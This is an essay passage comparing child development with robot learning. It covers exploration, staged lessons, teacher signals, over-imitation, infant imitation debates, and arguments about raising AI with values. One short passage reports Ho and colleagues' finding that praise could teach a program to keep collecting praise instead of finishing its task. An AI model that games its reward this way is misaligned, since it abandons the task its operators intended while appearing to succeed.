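*Developmental robotics* aims to build robots that learn as infants do, by exploring and by interacting with people. Scientific American's *Can Robots Be Programmed to Learn from Their Own Experiences?* describes a robot at Iowa State University that handled 36 objects, including hockey pucks and plastic food boxes. It identified 72% of them by sound alone after one action, such as shaking or dropping, and 99.2% after five. The robot also learned to recognise containers by dropping a small block on an object and then pushing the object. If the two tended to move together, the object was a container. The robot produced its own evidence, whereas a cloned policy learns only from what its teachers recorded.

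Other engineers have copied the order in which children meet problems. *Learning Prospective Robot Behavior* (Ou and Grupen, 2009) starts from an experiment in which infants reached for a spoonful of apple sauce. At first the infants favoured one hand whichever way the handle pointed. This failed when the handle was on the other side, and they gradually learned to take its direction into account. Ou and Grupen interpret this as a child keeping a general routine and modifying it only where it fails.

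Researchers tested this idea on a simulated robot that had to cross a grid of 900 squares with six doors, each controlled by a button on the grid. One program faced random combinations of closed doors from the start and needed about 30,000 attempts to learn the task. Another first learned a route with every door open, and then the researchers closed one door at a time. Whenever the route kept failing, the program identified which door signal predicted the failure and learned a detour to the right button. This program learned the task in fewer than 2,000 attempts.

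The order of the lessons doesn't fully explain the second program's success. The program also kept the door signals separate from the robot's position and reused its old route, and Ou and Grupen say that teaching in stages would not have been enough on its own. Because the detours were kept separate, learning them couldn't damage the original route. A robot whose lessons all change the same weights lacks this protection. When Zhu and colleagues taught π0.5 five tasks one after another without replay, it forgot most of what it had learned earlier.

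### Help that depends on the learner's signals

In *scaffolding*, a teacher helps with the parts of a task that a learner can't yet manage alone, and withdraws the help as the learner improves. People who supervise robot arms do something similar when they step in after progress stalls. A teacher needs to know what the learner has understood to give the right help, and children show this through their faces, gestures and questions.

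*Using perspective taking to learn from ambiguous demonstrations* (Breazeal, Berlin and colleagues, 2006) describes a humanoid robot, Leonardo, that gave its teacher signals of this kind. It looked at whatever the teacher pointed to and nodded when a lesson began or ended. When its confidence in its best guess about the task was below 0.5, it kept glancing at the teacher while it worked. After finishing, it leaned forward with its ears raised to invite feedback.

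In one demonstration, a person taught the robot Leonardo to turn on all the buttons on a table. Barriers hid two of the four buttons from the teacher but not from the robot, so the teacher showed the robot the task using only the other two. Leonardo's software kept separate records of what the robot and the teacher could see. The teacher's view suggested that the task was to turn on every button, while the robot's view suggested turning on only those that both could see. To settle the question, the robot pointed at a hidden button and looked at the teacher, who removed the barrier and confirmed that the button was part of the task.

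A policy cloned from these lessons would have left the hidden buttons off. Filtering out bad demonstrations wouldn't have helped either, because they all had the same gap. But Breazeal and colleagues showed only that the method could work in a scene with four buttons. They didn't compare it with another method or measure how often it misread a teacher.

Questions can also reveal what a demonstration leaves unclear. *Teach your robot well (Georgia Tech shows how)* (2012) reports two experiments by Maya Cakmak. In the first, volunteers acted as a robot learning a simple task. About 82% of their questions were about a feature of the task, such as "Can I pour salt from any height?" The rest were requests for another demonstration or questions about whether a particular action was right. In the second experiment, people taught a real robot that asked all three kinds of question, and 72% of them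 rated the feature questions as the smartest. The cup-placing arm would benefit from asking whether the height of a release matters. However, the results don't show which questions help a robot to learn.

De Greeff and Belpaeme (2015), in *Why Robots Should Be Social*, measured learning by having 38 people each teach a childlike robot through 50 rounds of a guessing game. In each round, the robot and its teacher saw pictures of three animals. The teacher secretly chose one and named its category, such as "mammal" or "insect", and the robot guessed which one the teacher meant. The teacher then told the robot whether it was right.

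For half the teachers, the robot first looked at the least familiar animal and said something like "I would like to learn this one." These teachers chose that animal 56% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. Their robots guessed correctly in 62.6% of rounds on average, compared with 56.6% for robots that expressed no preference. That is three more correct guesses in 50. A difference this large would arise by chance about 3% of the time.

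The reason for the gain is less clear. Teachers who followed the robot's signals more often got barely better results (a correlation of 0.09). The scores also came from the lessons, not a separate test. Teachers who saw the signals chose fewer mammals and more fish, so their robots may have faced easier questions. The gain appeared among women but not men, though with only 8 to 11 people in each group, this result needs repeating. The researchers also gave the robot a list of each animal's features, so it did not recognise the pictures itself.

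### Children copy needless actions too

Horner and Whiten (2005), in *Causal knowledge and imitation/emulation switching in chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes) and children*, found that children copied a pointless step in a demonstration even when they could see that it did nothing. They built a puzzle box with a hole in the top and another in the front. A demonstrator poked a stick into the top hole, where a barrier blocked it, and then used the stick to pull a reward out through the front. Only the second action was necessary. One version of the box was opaque, and the other was transparent, which made the barrier visible.

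Twelve young chimpanzees and 16 children aged three and four tried both versions. Chimpanzees that started with the opaque box copied the useless poking, but largely dropped it when they got the transparent one. Those that started with the transparent box left out the poking with both boxes. The children copied it with both. Among children who began with the opaque box, a median of 71% of stick insertions went into the useless hole, rising to 80% with the transparent box. The experimenter had told the children to do whatever they thought necessary and had left the room.

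Psychologists call this *over-imitation*. In one extreme case, mentioned in *The direct perception hypothesis*, a three-year-old twisted a pin 161 times after a demonstration, although the pin did nothing. Over-imitation also happens outside laboratories. In *Social Learning in the Real-World*, Whiten, Allan and colleagues (2016) disguised a puzzle box as an exhibit at Edinburgh Zoo and had an assistant pose as a visitor and open it. Most of the children and adults who watched copied every needless action, without knowing they were in an experiment.

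One explanation is that children misunderstand which actions cause a result. In *The Hidden Structure of Overimitation*, Lyons, Young and Keil (2007) used praise to train children to point out unnecessary actions, then told them to do only what was needed to open a new object. The children still copied the unnecessary steps. Lyons and colleagues concluded that children automatically treat an adult's deliberate actions on an unfamiliar object as causes of the result. Consistent with this, *Carry-over effects of tool functionality and previous unsuccessfulness increase overimitation in children* cites a finding that children copied an unnecessary action less when the demonstrator used different tools for the unnecessary and useful actions.

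Another explanation is that children copy to fit in or to follow what looks like a convention. *The Social Modulation of Imitation Fidelity in School-Age Children* found that children who copied a needless action on familiar objects rated it as sillier than those who left it out, so misunderstanding can't explain every case. *Evidence for a dual-process account of over-imitation* combines the two explanations. Children in that study at first copied kind and unkind people equally, but preferred to copy the kind ones once they knew several ways to do the task.

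Behaviour cloning would produce the same movements for a different reason. If every recording shows a stick going into the top hole, the loss is lowest when the policy puts the stick there, whether or not the box is transparent. The policy has no belief that the poking helps and no wish to fit in. The comparison with children therefore correctly predicts that a policy trained to copy will pick up needless steps, but it is a poor guide to removing them. Using a different tool for the useless step might make a child less likely to copy it, but a policy would learn to use both tools.

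The comparison could also mislead a teacher into expecting a robot to grow out of copying needless steps. According to *Is the Cultural Transmission of Irrelevant Tool Actions in Adult Humans*, over-imitation in humans increases with age, and adults copy needless tool actions more faithfully than preschool children do. Training a cloned policy on more recordings with the same needless step only makes it copy that step more accurately.

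### Do infants copy only what makes sense?

Research on younger children seems to point the other way. In *What should a robot learn from an infant?*, a keynote speech to roboticists, Gergely described an experiment in which an adult switched on a light by touching it with her forehead. When her hands lay free on the table, 69% of the 14-month-olds who watched later used their own foreheads, compared with 21% when she was holding a blanket around herself with both hands. Gergely's explanation is that the infants who saw her holding the blanket understood why she couldn't use her hands, while those who saw her hands free inferred that using the forehead must have some advantage.

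He proposes that infants link three things: a goal, an action and the constraints of the situation. They expect people and other agents to take the most efficient action available, which can be written as

$$a^*=\arg\min_a\, c(a\mid g,s),$$

where $c$ is the effort that action $a$ takes to reach goal $g$ in situation $s$. In another of his experiments, 12-month-olds watched an animated circle jump over an obstacle to reach a second circle. After the obstacle had gone, they looked longer at the circle if it still jumped than if it went straight across, which suggests that the needless jump surprised them.

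The robots that Jiang and colleagues trained on late corrections lacked this link between an action and the situation that justifies it. Gergely told the roboticists that copying actions would never be enough, because a robot also has to work out which actions to copy and when to reach the goal in its own way.

Later studies have reproduced the forehead result but disputed the explanation. *Rethinking 'Rational Imitation' in 14-Month-Old Infants* also found that infants copied the adult more often when her hands were free (71%) than when they were occupied holding a blanket (29%). But when infants had first got used to seeing her with her hands occupied, 73% copied her. If infants were reasoning about her hands, familiarity should have made no difference. The unusual blanket may instead have distracted the infants who weren't used to it.

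A second alternative is that infants may copy the movement more readily when the adult's hands are on the table because leaning forward is easier with their own hands there too. *Thirteen- to Sixteen-Months Old Infants Are Able to Imitate a Novel Act* describes a test in which the adult kept her hands on two balls on the table. Her hands were occupied, yet this was one of the two conditions in which infants copied her most. *Human Toddlers' Attempts to Match Two Simple Behaviors Provide No Evidence* found that when an adult hit a cup with her elbow while her hands were free, infants of the same age used their hands instead of copying her.

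Buttelmann and Zmyj (2012), in *Evaluating the empirical evidence for the two-stage-model of infant imitation*, reply that the results behind the posture explanation can be explained in other ways. The groups in the forehead experiments were small, often about 15 infants each, and the question remains open. Engineers don't have to wait for the answer, because a robot that works out why its teacher moved a certain way would avoid some bad habits even if infants don't do this. The dispute matters more to anyone who predicts that a robot will learn to copy selectively because infants do.

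### What a child brings to its lessons

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of AI, raised a more basic objection in a 2008 essay, *Detached Lever Fallacy*. The title refers to a science-fiction story in which a captain removes a lever from an alien ship, takes it to his own, and gains the aliens' ability to pass through asteroids. A real lever would do nothing without the machinery behind it, and Yudkowsky argues that the same is true of a loving upbringing. It affects children as it does because their brains evolved to respond to it, so there is no reason to expect the same response from a machine that lacks what evolution built into those brains.

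Ho and colleagues' experiments with praise support this. Similar praise could teach a program either to finish its task or to keep collecting praise, depending on how engineers had designed the program to respond.

Anthony Zador, a neuroscientist, makes a related argument in *A Critique of Pure Learning* (2019). Most of what animals do, he writes, does not come from clever learning after birth. Spiders can hunt as soon as they hatch, and young animals learn quickly because their brains are already highly organised. The genome can't list every connection, though. The human genome has about $3\times10^9$ letters, each carrying two bits, for a total of about $6\times10^9$ bits. Listing the targets of $10^{14}$ connections among $10^{11}$ neurons would take

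$$10^{14}\times\log_2 10^{11}\approx 3.7\times10^{15}\ \text{bits},$$

about 600,000 times as much. Zador concludes that the genome contains compact rules for wiring a brain, and that evolution has refined these rules over a very long time. If he is right, Turing was wrong about the blank notebook.

But the other part of Turing's proposal still holds. He expected the experimenter to do the work of evolution by designing the child machine. Developers of VLAs do something like this when they choose a network design and train it on images and text before it sees a robot. Such a robot starts with some knowledge rather than as a blank notebook, but that knowledge differs from what a baby inherits. Pretraining can teach a network what cups look like and which words go with them, but that doesn't mean the robot will seek a teacher's approval or notice a teacher's frown.

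Robots may lack the mechanisms that make a teaching method work for children, but this is a weaker objection to borrowing the method, because engineers can build those mechanisms. Ou and Grupen's program benefited from staged lessons because it could detect repeated failure and add a detour. The robot Leonardo could use a teacher's answer because its software had prepared two interpretations and could use the answer to choose between them. Giving the same lessons to a plain cloned policy would copy the teaching method without the mechanisms it depends on.

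### Exploring and looking for causes

Yiu, Kosoy and Gopnik (2023) argue in *Transmission Versus Truth, Imitation Versus Innovation* that large language and image models mainly pass on what people already know, while children also explore the world to find out what causes what. In one test, they asked children, adults and several language models how to draw a circle without a compass. The options included a ruler, which resembles a compass because people draw with both, and a teapot, which has a round base to trace. Children were better than the models at choosing objects that would work.

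The contrast fits behaviour cloning well. Network A in the brake light example can't test whether the light causes braking, whereas a curious child could press the switch and watch. De Haan and colleagues' programs did something similar to the child when they tried out different policies.

The comparison fits other kinds of robot learning less well. Reinforcement learning depends on trying things out, and the Iowa robot learned by shaking and dropping objects. The language models of 2023 are also weak evidence of what later systems can do. Children, for their part, don't always investigate. When given a transparent box, three- and four-year-olds followed the demonstrator while chimpanzees acted on what they could see, so a robot that copies needless steps is more like the children in this respect.

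### Teachers who picture a child or a dog

Even a poor comparison affects how people teach. Cakmak said people teach robots badly because they don't understand how robots learn, and compared this to the difficulty of training a dog, which doesn't learn as humans do. She offered the comparison as an illustration and didn't measure it in her experiments.

Booth, Sharma and colleagues, in *Revisiting Human-Robot Teaching and Learning Through the Lens of Human Concept Learning*, reviewed 35 papers on human-robot teaching. They argue that teachers understand an unfamiliar robot by comparing it to something they know, such as a person, an animal or another robot. The comparison shapes what they expect the robot to do and how they think it will use their feedback. In Zewe (2022), *How to help humans understand robots*, Serena Booth adds that people form such ideas with or without help, and that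 these can be wrong. For example, a robot arm that looks human but moves differently can confuse the people who work with it.

Teachers may also see a bad habit where there is none. Scientific American describes a robot called HERB that gripped coffee cups with one of its "thumbs" pointing down. This puzzled its researchers until they realised that bartenders use the same grip to lift a cup and turn it over in one smooth motion. Correcting the grip would have made the robot less efficient.

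Booth and colleagues recommend showing people a robot's behaviour in a planned order, based on a theory of how students learn concepts. For the cup-placing arm, a teacher would first watch the same release several times, then watch a differently trained arm in the same scene to see what the training had changed. Next, the original arm would work with other cups and tables, and finally everything would vary at once. None of the 35 papers followed this order, and Booth and colleagues ran no experiment to test whether it makes people better at correcting robots.

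Telling teachers how robots learn differently from children may be more useful than discouraging all comparisons, which would probably fail because people make them anyway. Teachers may demonstrate more carefully if they know that a policy will copy a fumble as readily as a careful movement. They also won't mistake a repeated error for stubbornness if they know that the policy retains nothing from the last lesson unless its weights or stored data have changed.

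### Can a machine be raised to behave well?

De Kai, a pioneer of machine translation, extends the comparison to values. He argues in *Raising AI* (2025) that people are already bringing up AI systems, whether they mean to or not, because these systems learn from what people write and do. In his view, everyone who supplies examples acts in part as a parent, and should think about the example they set and take responsibility for it.

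The robot experiments support much of this. Careless lessons ruined how the cup-placing arm released cups, although its owner would never have asked it to be careless. Rules can't cover every situation a robot will meet, so examples have to fill the gaps. If a policy copies what its teachers do, they share responsibility for the result, whether or not the machine has feelings or a childlike mind.

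It is harder to show that good examples produce good values. Two policies can behave identically in every recorded situation and differently elsewhere, as the networks with and without a view of the brake light did. A robot that has watched only gentle people may have learned to be gentle, or it may have learned to move slowly in rooms that look like the ones in its recordings. Parents can't see inside a child's head either, but they can draw on long experience of how other children, with similar brains, turned out. The makers of a new kind of machine have no such record, so they have to test how it behaves in unfamiliar situations.

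At a conference in Las Vegas in August 2025, Geoffrey Hinton, whose research helped to found modern AI, compared AI to the parent instead of the child. He suggested giving AI systems something like maternal instincts, so that machines more capable than people would protect them as a mother protects her baby. Fei-Fei Li, another leading AI researcher, disagreed with this framing and called for AI that preserves human dignity and agency. Hinton's proposal agrees with much of Yudkowsky's argument, because it relies on a built-in disposition and not on upbringing. Hinton said he didn't know how to build such a disposition.

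A robot's teachers also have options that parents don't. They can repeat the robot's training with one teacher left out, as Pathak and Krishna did, or restore last month's policy if this month's training went wrong. But a bad lesson in a shared policy can reach every robot in a fleet with the next update, whereas one taught to a child mostly stays with that child.
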